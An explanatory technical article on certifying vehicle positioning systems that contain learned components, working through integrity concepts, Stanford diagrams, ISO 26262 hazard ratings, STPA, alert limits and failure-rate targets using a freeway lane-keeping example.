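# Functional safety certification of learned components in vehicle positioning systems

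## How vehicles estimate their position and what functional safety requires

An automated vehicle steers using an estimate of its own position. The sensors, maps and software that produce this estimate make up its positioning system. They increasingly include learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Most are neural networks that interpret images from cameras or from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Functional safety is the engineering discipline concerned with harm that follows when protective equipment fails to work as it should. Its standards were developed for hardware that wears out and software that programmers write from a specification. A neural network fits neither description well, and engineers disagree about how an assessor could certify a positioning system that depends on one.

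### A car on a freeway

One example is a mid-size car that keeps its lane on a US freeway with nobody steering. The lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car about 1.85, according to figures compiled at Ford in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), so a perfectly centred car has a little under 0.9 metres of room on each side. The car carries a satellite receiver, an inertial measurement unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes), wheel-speed sensors, six cameras and a high-definition map of the lane lines and road edges. A neural network compares the camera images with the map. Commercial systems are similar. Bosch's product page for *localization for automated driving* describes a combination of radar, cameras, a map, corrected satellite positions and inertial sensing. The inertial unit carries the estimate forward when the satellite connection drops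 or the surroundings offer too few features.

Each source has a weakness. A satellite receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time, but its cheap clock drifts by the equivalent of hundreds of metres per second (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, 2026). The receiver must therefore solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates, which requires at least four satellites. Errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks, along with atmospheric delays, add to the uncertainty. Correction services based on networks of ground stations can reduce the position error to decimetres if the receiver has a reasonably clear view of the sky. The inertial unit needs no outside signal and responds very fast, but it measures only changes in motion, so small errors accumulate until an absolute measurement corrects them.

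A neural network could do the camera's part of the job. *Efficient End-to-end Visual Localization for Autonomous Driving with Decoupled BEV Neural Matching* (Miao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts from a rough position, cuts out the surrounding piece of map, and converts both the map and the six camera images into top-down grids of numerical features. It then tests 21 rotations within 2 degrees either way, 21 shifts along the road within 2 metres, and 11 sideways shifts within 1 metre. The network scores how well the two grids agree for each candidate correction, turns the scores into probabilities, and outputs the most probable correction. On nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, the mean error was 0.13 metres sideways and 0.19 metres along the road.

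The network's probabilities over the eleven sideways candidates add up to one whatever the images show. This matters for safety because the network still returns the most probable candidate when all of them are wrong, as happens when the rough starting position is a whole lane (3.6 metres) off. The published test could not have exposed this, because Miao and colleagues drew their starting errors from the same one-metre range that the network searches.

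A filter merges the sources into one estimate. The classic choice is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that carries a position estimate together with a variance (the square of its expected error) and alternates between two steps. In the prediction step the inertial data move the estimate forward and the variance grows. In the update step a new measurement arrives, and the filter shifts the estimate towards it by the fraction

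$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance assigned to the measurement. The variance then shrinks to $(1-K)P$.

Suppose the predicted sideways position has an expected error of 0.30 metres, and the camera network places the car 0.40 metres further left with an expected error of 0.15. Then $K$ is 0.8, the estimate moves 0.32 metres, and its expected error falls to 0.13. Now suppose the camera measurement comes labelled with an expected error of only 0.05 metres. The estimate moves 0.39 metres and the filter reports an expected error of 5 centimetres. If the measurement was wrong, the car now has a position that is some 40 centimetres off and looks excellent. (Some vehicles use graph optimisation in place of a filter, solving for a series of positions together; *B$^2$F-Map* (2026) describes such a system for production vehicles. The weighting of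 measurements matters there just as much.)

### Four places where learning enters

The most familiar use is detection, in which a network finds lane lines, signs or poles in the image and conventional geometry estimates the vehicle's position from them. NVIDIA describes a module of this kind, in which networks detect lane boundaries, signs, poles and road edges and the software then scores thousands of possible viewpoints against a map. The vehicles in *B$^2$F-Map* project detected lane markings onto the ground and align them with the map by iterative closest point, which repeatedly pairs each detected point with the nearest map point and shifts the whole set to reduce the distances. An engineer can inspect the intermediate detections to see whether a lane line is in the wrong place.

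Learned networks can also do the matching itself. *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) traces the move from Kalman-filter methods that align detected lane lines with a precise map to networks that compare images and maps in a learned feature space. The learned features improve accuracy, but a reviewer cannot interpret them. When Miao and colleagues gave their matching stage recognisable map elements (lane dividers, crossings, road boundaries) instead of the raw learned features, the mean sideways error rose from 0.14 to 0.25 metres, and the error along the road from 0.27 to 0.68 metres. The recognisable version also used fewer feature channels, which may account for some of the difference.

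In satellite positioning, learned classifiers sort signals by how they reached the antenna, since buildings and sometimes other vehicles reflect them. Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons*, distinguish two effects that are often given the same name. In multipath reception, the direct signal arrives together with reflected copies, which distort the receiver's timing and can make the measured distance too long or too short. In non-line-of-sight reception, something blocks the direct path and the receiver locks onto a reflection, whose longer path makes the measured distance too long. Both effects depend on the immediate surroundings, so no general formula corrects them. The software has to assess each satellite's signal and then exclude it, reduce its weight or correct it. Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Urban GNSS Positioning Reliability via Conservative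 Satellite Selection Using Unanimous Voting*, trained three different classifiers and used a satellite only when all three agreed with enough confidence. In dense urban tests, this raised both the share of successful position fixes and the share in which the computed region contained the receiver, although the classifiers still made mistakes. The freeway car faces this problem mainly where the road runs between tall buildings.

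Finally, a network can predict $R$, the uncertainty of a measurement, for which an engineer would traditionally tune one fixed value. In *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025), a network predicts a new covariance (the multidimensional form of a variance) for every lidar scan. On held-out parts of ten recorded drives, the resulting trajectories were generally as good as or better than those with a constant covariance. *Neural Augmented Kalman Filters for Road Network assisted GNSS positioning* (2025) uses a network to match the vehicle to a road segment on a map and predict the uncertainty of that match along and across the road. For cameras, *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the error as a mixture of several bell curves, on the grounds that camera errors do not follow a single one.

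When a detector, matcher or signal classifier errs, the filter receives a bad measurement, and if the uncertainty predictor also errs, the filter cannot discount that measurement correctly. Training only partly guards against this. The road-map network learns its uncertainties by minimising the mean squared error of the filter's final position, which rewards good average performance but does not directly test whether very large errors are as rare as the predicted variance implies.

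### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy describes typical performance, usually as the error that 95 per cent of estimates stay below. Integrity is the trust a user can place in the position supplied, and it includes timely warning when the position is unfit for use. The terms come from aviation. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's online reference on satellite navigation, civil aviation usually sets accuracy at the 95th percentile and integrity further into the tail of the error distribution, between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent.

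Good accuracy does not imply good integrity, as the camera network's results illustrate. Its mean sideways error is 0.13 metres, and its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 0.21 metres. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 1.6. It would be 1.25 if the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, so large errors are more frequent than a bell curve with the same mean error would suggest. These two figures are not enough to determine how often the error reaches 0.7 metres.

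That distance matters because of the alert limit, the largest position error that the vehicle's task can safely tolerate. For a mid-size car on a freeway, Reid and colleagues set it at 0.72 metres sideways, which is the room beside the car less an allowance for curves and heading errors. Because the car does not know its true position, and so cannot measure its error, it computes a protection level, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a stated small probability. The position counts as usable while the protection level is below the alert limit, and the system raises an alert when it is above. Availability is the share of time that the position is usable.

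These quantities trade off against one another. If a positioning system always reported a protection level of ten metres, its actual error would rarely exceed that bound, but no car could use it to stay in its lane. Most of the engineering effort goes into producing bounds that are tight enough to use and still contain the actual error.

Integrity risk is the probability, per hour or per operation, that the error is dangerous and no alert follows. Navipedia's basic definition omits the missing alert for simplicity, while Chowdhury (2020), in *Integrity Concept for the Safe Operation of the Swift Navigation Positioning System*, a white paper from a positioning supplier, includes it. The time to alert is the longest permissible delay between the error going out of tolerance and the warning. For certain aircraft approaches, ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, from a group of US and European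 aviation and space bodies, requires a warning to the pilot within six seconds. A car at 130 kilometres per hour covers about 217 metres in that time. Chowdhury gives a target of 100 milliseconds for Swift's software to reach its safe state after a failure begins, during which the same car would travel 3.6 metres.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) uses these terms to define a simple operating rule for vehicles in road tunnels. A vehicle is in the nominal state while the protection level stays within the alert limit and all checks pass. It moves to a degraded state when the bound grows too large or the sensors observe too little, and to a fallback state when timing, vehicle identity or the bound itself is invalid. The paper also cautions that a computed bound is only a candidate for a protection level until somebody has measured how often the true error stays inside it, a caution that also applies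 outside tunnels.

### The Stanford diagram

To make that measurement, engineers drive with a much more precise reference system on board and compare afterwards. They plot each moment as a point, with the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical one. The result is a Stanford diagram, named after the university where researchers developed it for satellite-based aircraft navigation. Points above the diagonal are moments when the bound held. The alert limit adds a vertical and a horizontal line, and together the lines mark out four outcomes. With the freeway car's limit of 0.72 metres, they might look like this:

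| True error | Protection level | Outcome | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 0.50 m | Normal operation | The car keeps its lane and no alert sounds |
| 0.15 m | 0.90 m | Unavailable | An alert ends lane keeping, although the position was good |
| 0.60 m | 0.50 m | Misleading information | The bound has failed, but the error is still tolerable |
| 1.10 m | 0.50 m | Hazardously misleading information | The car may be 0.2 m over the line, with no alert |

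The unavailable case reduces comfort and, if it happens often, makes the whole function less useful, but the system has behaved safely. An error of 1.10 metres with a protection level of 0.90 would also count as unavailable, because the alert still came even though the bound was wrong. The third row matters even though nothing bad happens, because a bound that fails at 0.60 metres gives no reason to expect that it will hold at 1.10. Some aviation writers count any true error above the protection level as hazardously misleading, as in a National Academies text on satellite navigation.

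A diagram that shows no misleading information is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ordinarily uses all the satellites in view, and the good ones can hide one whose error is badly bounded. A user whose receiver has dropped some of the good satellites is then exposed to that error. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, studied this problem in satellite-based augmentation for aircraft, in which geostationary satellites broadcast corrections to the positioning signals and the data a receiver uses to compute its error bounds. They recomputed the error and the bound for every combination of four or more satellites, which gave more than 17 million combinations from one day of data sampled once per second. On a bad day in the Canary Islands, for a test system not meant for safety use, the ordinary diagram showed no misleading information, while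 the expanded one showed a great deal. Test drives of the freeway car can miss a similar problem, because good satellite reception can mask a poor camera measurement until the car enters a tunnel and loses that reception.

### What functional safety adds

The integrity vocabulary describes how a position estimate can mislead. Functional safety covers the equipment meant to prevent a misleading position from causing injury, and how dependable that equipment has to be. Its central idea is the safety function, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), using the wording of IEC 61508, defines as a function meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event. For the freeway car, the hazardous event is leaving the lane because its position estimate is wrong. One safety function is to detect that the position may be out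 of tolerance and bring the car to a safe state in time.

The safe state depends on which part of the system is being considered. ISO 26262, as Chowdhury summarises it, defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. For Swift's positioning software, the safe state is one in which the rest of the vehicle must treat its positions as unreliable. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour must then still hand over to an attentive driver, or slow down and stop somewhere sensible using whatever sensing remains. A car in a curve cannot abandon the manoeuvre and try again, as an aircraft on approach often can.

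Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a cracked solder joint in the gyroscope. Its timing is unpredictable, but experience with many identical parts yields a failure rate, and a designer can add redundant parts until the combined rate is low enough. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design or the process. If a programmer has mixed up two map coordinate systems, every car with that software makes the same error in the same place, and so does an identical backup computer. Only a change to the design or the process removes such a failure. ISO/IEC note that functional safety work focused on random failures when safety functions were purely hardware, and shifted to systematic failures as software took over. The standards address systematic failures by prescribing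 traceable requirements, reviews, and defined test methods.

Safety standards use grades to set how much of this a function needs. IEC 61508 uses the safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each level allows a tenth of the dangerous failure rate of the level below. ISO 26262 uses the automotive safety integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D, which sets how rigorously a safety requirement must be developed. Reid and colleagues place ASIL D roughly level with SIL 3, but this is a working approximation, and no official conversion exists. In both schemes the grade applies to a particular safety function or requirement, so a component such as a camera has no grade on its own, however good it is.

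Now suppose that low sun washes out the lane lines and the freeway car's network returns a position half a metre off. No part has broken, and the software runs exactly as its developers released it. Automotive engineers call this a performance insufficiency, a limit in what a fault-free system can do, and it is one reason why four documents bear on the car:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard, across industries, for safety functions that electrical, electronic and programmable systems carry out.
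- ISO 26262 adapts that approach to road vehicles and covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, from performance insufficiencies or from foreseeable misuse.
- ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

ISO/IEC observe that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

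### What "certified" means

A functional safety certificate records an independent assessor's finding that a product, or a company's development process, conforms to a named standard. Certificates come from assessment companies, such as the German TÜV organisations, rather than from the bodies that write the standards. ISO 26262 requires independent assessment for the more demanding safety levels, but the assessor may work for the same company if they are sufficiently independent of the people responsible for the product. Suppliers get outside certificates largely because their customers want them.

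A certificate for a positioning component may support the regulatory process for the whole vehicle, but it does not replace that process. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate and order recalls afterwards.

A component certificate also has conditions attached. Suppliers usually develop a positioning engine before they know which vehicles will use it, so they have to assume the requirements it will have to meet. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. Chowdhury lists these assumptions for Swift's engine. The engine supplies a position and a protection level that the true error should exceed with a probability below a fixed target. It must reach its safe state faster than the vehicle's time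 to alert. The vehicle maker sets the alert limit and the time to alert, so an assessor who looks only at the engine cannot check whether 0.72 metres is the right alert limit for a particular car on a particular road.

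## From a position error to an integrity target

Before a supplier can design the positioning system, the vehicle maker has to specify an ASIL, an alert limit and a tolerable integrity risk. The ASIL comes from a hazard analysis, the alert limit from the geometry of lanes and cars, and the integrity risk from crash statistics. The ASIL and the integrity risk overlap only partly, though engineers often treat them as the same requirement. They differ most for software and learned components.

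### Rating the hazard

In the hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262, engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation and call the combination a hazardous event. They rate each event on three scales, none of which describes how likely the malfunction is. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or death). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in that driving situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the people involved could hardly avoid the harm.

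Companies rarely publish these analyses. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road safety regulator, is an exception. It analyzes a generic lane-keeping system, and its ratings apply to the freeway car with little change.

The malfunction is an undetected sideways error, such as the 1.10 metres in the Stanford diagram example, which put the car about 0.2 metres over the line. The hazardous event is this lane departure at up to 130 kilometres per hour on a divided highway, with nobody ready to steer. Becker and colleagues assume that the car then hits a rigid roadside obstacle, which gives a severity rating of S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time at high speed on divided highways, which gives an exposure rating of E4. A driver who is not watching cannot react in time, which gives a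 controllability rating of C3.

In the standard's lookup table, S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, through C, B and A to "quality management", where ordinary development practice is enough. A disagreement over one rating can therefore change the result. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) analysed a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental. They also rated a loss of steering on a highway S3 and C3, but they gave highway driving only a medium probability, E3, and arrived at ASIL C. For a function that operates only on freeways, E4 is easier to defend.

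Much of this rests on expert opinion. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published every rating for a vehicle that shields roadworks on German motorway hard shoulders and travels at no more than 12 kilometres per hour. Experts supplied all the severity and controllability ratings from experience. Even for a vehicle with so few functions, they needed several rounds to agree, and they added one of the safety goals only late in the process.

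A safety goal is the top-level requirement that follows from a hazardous event. For the freeway car, the goal could be that an undetected position error must not cause the car to leave its lane (ASIL D). The positioning system must then raise an alert, within the time to alert, whenever its sideways error might exceed the alert limit.

After an alert, the car must still reach a safe state. Becker and colleagues list several, including lower speed, a handover after a warning period, a controlled stop at the roadside and, when all redundant elements have failed, a stop in the lane with hazard lights on. To stop at the roadside, the car still needs to know where the roadside is. They also rate the sudden loss of lane centring as a separate hazard, which also gets ASIL D when nobody is supervising the lane centring. A positioning system that meets one safety goal by raising frequent alerts can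 therefore endanger another.

Becker and colleagues leave the permitted times "to be determined", but the freeway car's 0.87 metres of room on each side gives a rough figure. If a false position moves the car sideways at 0.4 metres per second, a drift speed that appears throughout the ratings of Stolte and colleagues, its wheels reach the line in about 2.2 seconds. At 1 metre per second, they reach it in 0.9 seconds. Detection, the alert and the corrective manoeuvre all have to fit into that interval. The 100 milliseconds that Swift allows its software would take up only a small part of it.

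### When a driver supervises

Engineers describe automation by levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 the car needs no driver, although a Level 4 car can do without one only under defined conditions. Becker and colleagues assigned these ASILs to the hazards that matter most for positioning:

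| Hazard | Attentive driver (Levels 1 and 2) | Inattentive driver at Level 2, and Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane | B | D |
| The system steers too much and drives the car out of its lane | D | D |
| Lane centring stops without warning | B | D |

A position error can cause either kind of lane departure. If the estimate stays at the lane centre while the car drifts, the system steers too little. If the estimate jumps sideways, the controller steers the car out of its lane. A supervising driver therefore does not automatically lower the positioning system's rating to ASIL B. The ASIL D rating for excessive steering assumes no limit on how hard the system can steer.

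Stolte and colleagues at first rated their goal of staying off the lane markings ASIL D, which applied to environment perception, control logic and actuators alike. They then added a separate goal that caps the steering angle. The new goal took over the ASIL D rating, and the lane-marking goal fell to ASIL B, because a vehicle that drifts slowly out of the hard shoulder gives other drivers time to react. Such a cap is simple, conventional software, but it would help the freeway car less. A sideways drift of 0.4 metres per second requires a heading error of about 7 degrees at 12 kilometres per hour, but only about 0.6 degrees at 130, and the car must still be able to follow bends.

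The ASIL B ratings also depend on an attentive driver. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration, and others in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. They therefore analysed Level 2 twice, once for systems that keep the driver engaged and once for systems that do not. Their companion report, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), treats inattention at Level 2 as foreseeable misuse, which the designer has to anticipate.

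With severity and exposure unchanged, ASIL B requires a controllability of C1. Under ISO 26262 guidance, C1 applies only when at least 99 per cent of drivers would avoid harm, and anything below 90 per cent is C3. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) cites a takeover failure rate of about 37 per cent and uses 40 per cent in its risk model. At that rate, controllability would be C3 and the rating would stay at ASIL D. An undetected position error is also harder on the driver than an ordinary takeover, because the driver has to notice the drift without a warning. A maker can defend ASIL B for a supervised freeway car only if it limits the steering and can show that drivers stay attentive.

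### What STPA adds

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson introduced in 2004, starts from commands rather than from a malfunction, as the analysis so far has done. Analysts list the accidents and hazards they want to prevent, and draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they identify unsafe control actions, which are situations where it would be dangerous to omit the command, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could lead a controller to take one of these actions. This often leads them to the controller's process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls.

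In the freeway car, the command is a steering correction and the position estimate is part of the process model. One unsafe control action is a correction to the left when the car is already left of its path. This could happen because the camera network started from a position one lane off and chose the best match from candidates that were all wrong, and the filter then accepted the result. It could also happen because roadworks have moved the lane lines since the map survey. In both cases every component works as designed, so a search for broken parts would not find the cause.

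Becker and colleagues applied both STPA and an older method, the hazard and operability study, in which analysts combine each function with guidewords such as "more than intended". With the older method, they derived 153 malfunctions from 24 functions, and 113 of these led to a hazard. With STPA, they derived 48 unsafe control actions from six commands. At the vehicle level, the two methods found nearly the same hazards. STPA added only the case in which neither the driver nor the system is steering, which the analysts merged into an existing hazard about handovers.

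The gain from STPA was in the causes, of which it yielded 1,005. That count should be interpreted with care because the analysts went through the system one component or connection at a time. External disturbances and interactions with other vehicle parts account for 601 of the causes. Software errors account for 29, incomplete or incorrect process models and calibrations for 27, and inaccurate sensor measurements for 5. A learned component would mostly fail in ways covered by these last three categories, so the totals are a poor guide to where its risk lies.

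At Continental, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues identified 24 possible accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. One of the unsafe control actions is failing to supply a valid trajectory at high speed on a highway, and one of its causes is wrong data from the servers that support the vehicle. They found STPA and the ISO 26262 procedure complementary. STPA finds hazards that involve no failure but does not rate risk, so they rated its hazards with the ISO 26262 procedure and used the resulting driving situations in the later STPA steps.

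Of the two kinds of cause, malfunctions fall under ISO 26262 and performance insufficiencies under ISO 21448. An acceptable level of safety requires controlling both, according to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) combined STPA with an early version of ISO 21448 for a Level 3 highway system. They looked for triggering events, the conditions that expose a limitation, in satellite positioning, maps and the algorithm that computes the car's own position.

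For the freeway car, this means the ASIL D does not, strictly speaking, cover a position error caused by low sun in a fault-free network. ISO 21448 has no ASILs and leaves developers to define and justify their own acceptance criteria. An integrity risk per hour covers the error whatever its cause.

### From lane width to alert limit

The alert limit follows from a short calculation. Reid and colleagues draw a box around the vehicle, $x$ wide and $y$ long, and let it grow until its corners touch the edge of the lane. If the lane has width $w$ and its centre line bends with radius $r$, its outer edge has radius $R_{out} = r + w/2$ and its inner edge $R_{in} = r - w/2$. The widest box that fits is then

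$$x = \sqrt{R_{out}^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^2} - R_{in}$$

On a straight road, $x$ equals the lane width. In a bend, $x$ is smaller because the corners of a long box swing outwards. The sideways limit is half the difference between $x$ and the vehicle's width.

They design for the largest passenger vehicle in the US road standards, which is 2.1 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. On freeways they allow an error of 1.5 metres along the road in each direction, which makes the box 8.8 metres long. In a 3.6-metre lane with a radius of 150 metres, $x$ is 3.54 metres, so the limit on sideways error is (3.54 − 2.1)/2, or 0.72 metres.

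This budget also has to cover errors in orientation, because a box that points the wrong way takes up more of the lane. As a rule of thumb, an orientation error widens the box on each side by the vehicle's length times the error in radians. The paper allows 1.5 degrees, or 0.026 radians, which uses up 0.15 metres and leaves 0.57 metres for the sideways position error. For the narrower, shorter freeway car, the same steps give 0.85 metres before the deduction and 0.72 after it. The figure 0.72 is therefore both the whole budget of the largest passenger vehicle and the part left for position in a mid-size car.

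On local streets, the limiting case is a 3-metre lane that curves with a radius of 20 metres. A car turning a right-angled corner needs similar lateral and longitudinal precision, so Reid and colleagues set both limits at 0.33 metres. An orientation error of half a degree uses up about 0.04 metres of that, leaving 0.29 metres for position error. Reid and colleagues exclude the 2.7-metre lanes found on some residential streets as too rare to set the requirement. The same vehicle would have only 0.30 metres on each side in such a lane, even on a straight road.

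In 2022, Reid and colleagues gave the lane-keeping limits as 0.72 metres on freeways and 0.33 on local streets, which looks like a relaxation. They are the same boxes before any deduction, and errors in position, orientation and the map now all have to fit inside them. Once the paper has deducted orientation, 0.58 and 0.29 metres remain for position and map together. It then divides this equally between the two. Independent errors add as squares,

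$$\sigma_{total}^2 = \sigma_{loc}^2 + \sigma_{map}^2$$

so each share is the total divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or 0.41 metres on freeways and 0.21 on local streets. The figure to compare with the 0.57 metres of 2019 is thus 0.41, which is considerably stricter. An equal split would reduce the freeway car's 0.72 metres to 0.51.

Whether the car needs to reserve a share for the map depends on the sensor. A satellite receiver reports a position on the globe, so if the map has a lane line 0.3 metres too far left, the car will drive 0.3 metres too far left. A camera network that places the car relative to the mapped lines shifts its estimate along with the map, so the two offsets largely cancel. The square-root rule also allows too much map error, because it suits errors that vary independently from one moment to the next, whereas a surveying mistake stays fixed and affects every car that passes. If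 the two errors added directly in the worst case, each share on a freeway would be 0.29 metres.

### From fatal crashes to a failure rate

The alert limit fixes how large an error may be. To fix how often a larger one may go undetected, Reid and colleagues borrow a method from civil aviation and work backwards from a target level of safety:

$$\underbrace{2\times10^{-10}}_{\text{fatal crashes per mile}} = \underbrace{10^{-2}}_{\text{fatal crashes per failure}} \times \big(\underbrace{10^{-8}}_{\text{vehicle}} + \underbrace{10^{-8}}_{\text{automated driver}}\big)$$

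The left-hand side comes from US commercial aviation, which averaged 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per vehicle mile from 2010 to 2015. The paper converts deaths into fatal crashes and rounds down. US roads had 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile in 2016, so meeting the target would make them about 47 times safer, although the paper describes a hundredfold improvement.

The factor of 10⁻² is the assumed fraction of failures that are fatal. One in 172 police-reported road crashes was fatal, and the paper rounds this up to one in 100, which makes the requirement stricter. Counting lane departures without a crash and unreported crashes would lower the true ratio further. But the ratio averages over all crashes, and a car that leaves its lane at 130 kilometres per hour may be more likely than average to cause a death. The paper claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

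They divide the remaining 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile equally between the vehicle's mechanical and electrical systems and the software and sensors that replace the driver. The vehicle's half is close to present performance. Vehicle faults cause 2 per cent of the about 5.8 million crashes reported each year over 3 trillion miles, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile.

Localization is allotted 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, a tenth of the automated driver's half of the failure budget. Its share is small because planning depends on localization and control depends on planning, so a position error affects both. A failure here means hazardous misleading information. The paper converts the limit to an hourly rate by multiplying it by speeds from 10 to 85 miles per hour, which gives 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and adopts the stricter limit of 10⁻⁸. At 130 kilometres per hour, the freeway car could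 fail at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and still stay within the per-mile budget.

For supervised cars, Reid and colleagues derived a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour in 2022, a hundred times more lenient. Most of the difference comes from a more modest safety goal. The 2022 model lets the assistance system fail as often as a human driver does today and relies for the improvement on the supervising driver, who catches 60 per cent of failures. This makes the roads about 2.5 times safer instead of 47 times. Supervision itself accounts for little of the difference, because it lets the system fail only 2.5 times as often for the same number of crashes.

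### From a failure rate to an accuracy figure

Reid and colleagues convert their limits into 95 per cent accuracies by assuming that errors are Gaussian. Under that assumption, a fraction of 10⁻⁸ of errors lie more than 5.73 standard deviations from the mean. For a limit of 0.57 metres to equal 5.73 standard deviations, the standard deviation must be 0.10 metres. Since 95 per cent of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations, the required accuracy is about 0.20 metres. The freeway car's limit of 0.72 metres requires an accuracy of about 0.25 metres.

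A positioning system that is much worse than 0.20 metres at 95 per cent is unlikely to meet the target, but one that achieves 0.20 metres may still miss it by a wide margin. If the errors follow a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, with the same 95 per cent accuracy, an error above 0.57 metres occurs about once in 5,000 measurements instead of once in 100 million, and the 10⁻⁸ bound rises to 1.23 metres. The paper notes that real localization errors may not be Gaussian, and the camera results in the previous section also suggest this.

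The calculation also treats a rate per hour as a fraction of measurements, which is a different quantity. If the error took a new, independent value every 10 seconds, it would have 360 chances per hour to exceed the limit. The probability of exceeding it each time could then be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, so the limit would have to lie 6.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the required accuracy would tighten to 0.17 metres. The 0.20-metre figure is therefore best treated as a rough design aim.

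### Is ASIL D a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour?

Reid and colleagues support their target by comparing it with the highest standard in ISO 26262, which they identify as ASIL D and give as 10 failures per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That number does appear in ISO 26262, but it applies to something narrower than a localization failure.

Part 5 of ISO 26262 sets target values for how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal, as an average per hour over the vehicle's operating life. These targets do not cover systematic failures, which include all software errors. For software, a higher ASIL requires stricter development methods but sets no target rate. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues describe the resulting argument as one from best practice, and doubt that following the guideline makes a product safe. In their requirements for lane centring, Becker and colleagues likewise refer to numerical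 fault metrics for hardware, but for software they require validation "commensurate with the criticality" of the function and give no rate.

Both papers on localization requirements include a table that lines up the levels of several standards by failure rate. Its automotive column differs from the hardware targets in ISO 26262-5:

| Level | Failures per hour in the table of Reid and colleagues | Random hardware failures per hour in ISO 26262-5 |
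|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No target |
| ASIL B | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) |
| ASIL C | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |

The IEC 61508 column agrees with part 1 of that standard, which allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a SIL 3 function in continuous operation and a tenth of that for SIL 4. Under that standard, too, developers calculate the rate for random hardware failures and address software through prescribed methods. By rate alone, the ASIL D hardware target would correspond to SIL 4, yet engineers usually place ASIL D near SIL 3, as the table does. The table thus reflects a rough consensus about rigour, and its rates differ from those in ISO 26262. The discrepancy also affects the supervised car. In 2022, Reid and colleagues placed their 10⁻⁶ per hour in the range of ASIL B, although ISO 26262-5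 recommends a tenth of that rate for ASIL B hardware.

Neither requirement implies the other. The freeway car's positioning computer can meet the hardware target for ASIL D and still report a wrong position every evening when low sun shines into the camera, because glare is not a hardware failure. A positioning system with an excellent record on the road would not satisfy ASIL D if its developers could not trace the software to its requirements.

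There is still a good case for using 10⁻⁸ per hour. The risk allocation produces the figure without reference to ASIL D, so the derivation does not depend on that comparison. The derivation's weak points are the crash ratio and the choice of aviation as the benchmark, both of which can be checked and changed. The figure also limits the rate of the event that endangers people, a wrong position without an alert, whether the cause is a cracked solder joint, a reflected satellite signal or a misread lane line. Finally, a protection level has no meaning without a stated limit on the probability that the true error exceeds it.

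Aviation and rail specify positioning in the same way. Fully automatic aircraft landing allows a probability of 10⁻⁹ per 150-second approach, equivalent to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and train control allows 10⁻⁹ per hour. The probability for the car is comparable, but its limit of 0.57 metres is much smaller than the aircraft's vertical alert limit of 5 metres or the 2.5 metres for telling parallel railway tracks apart.

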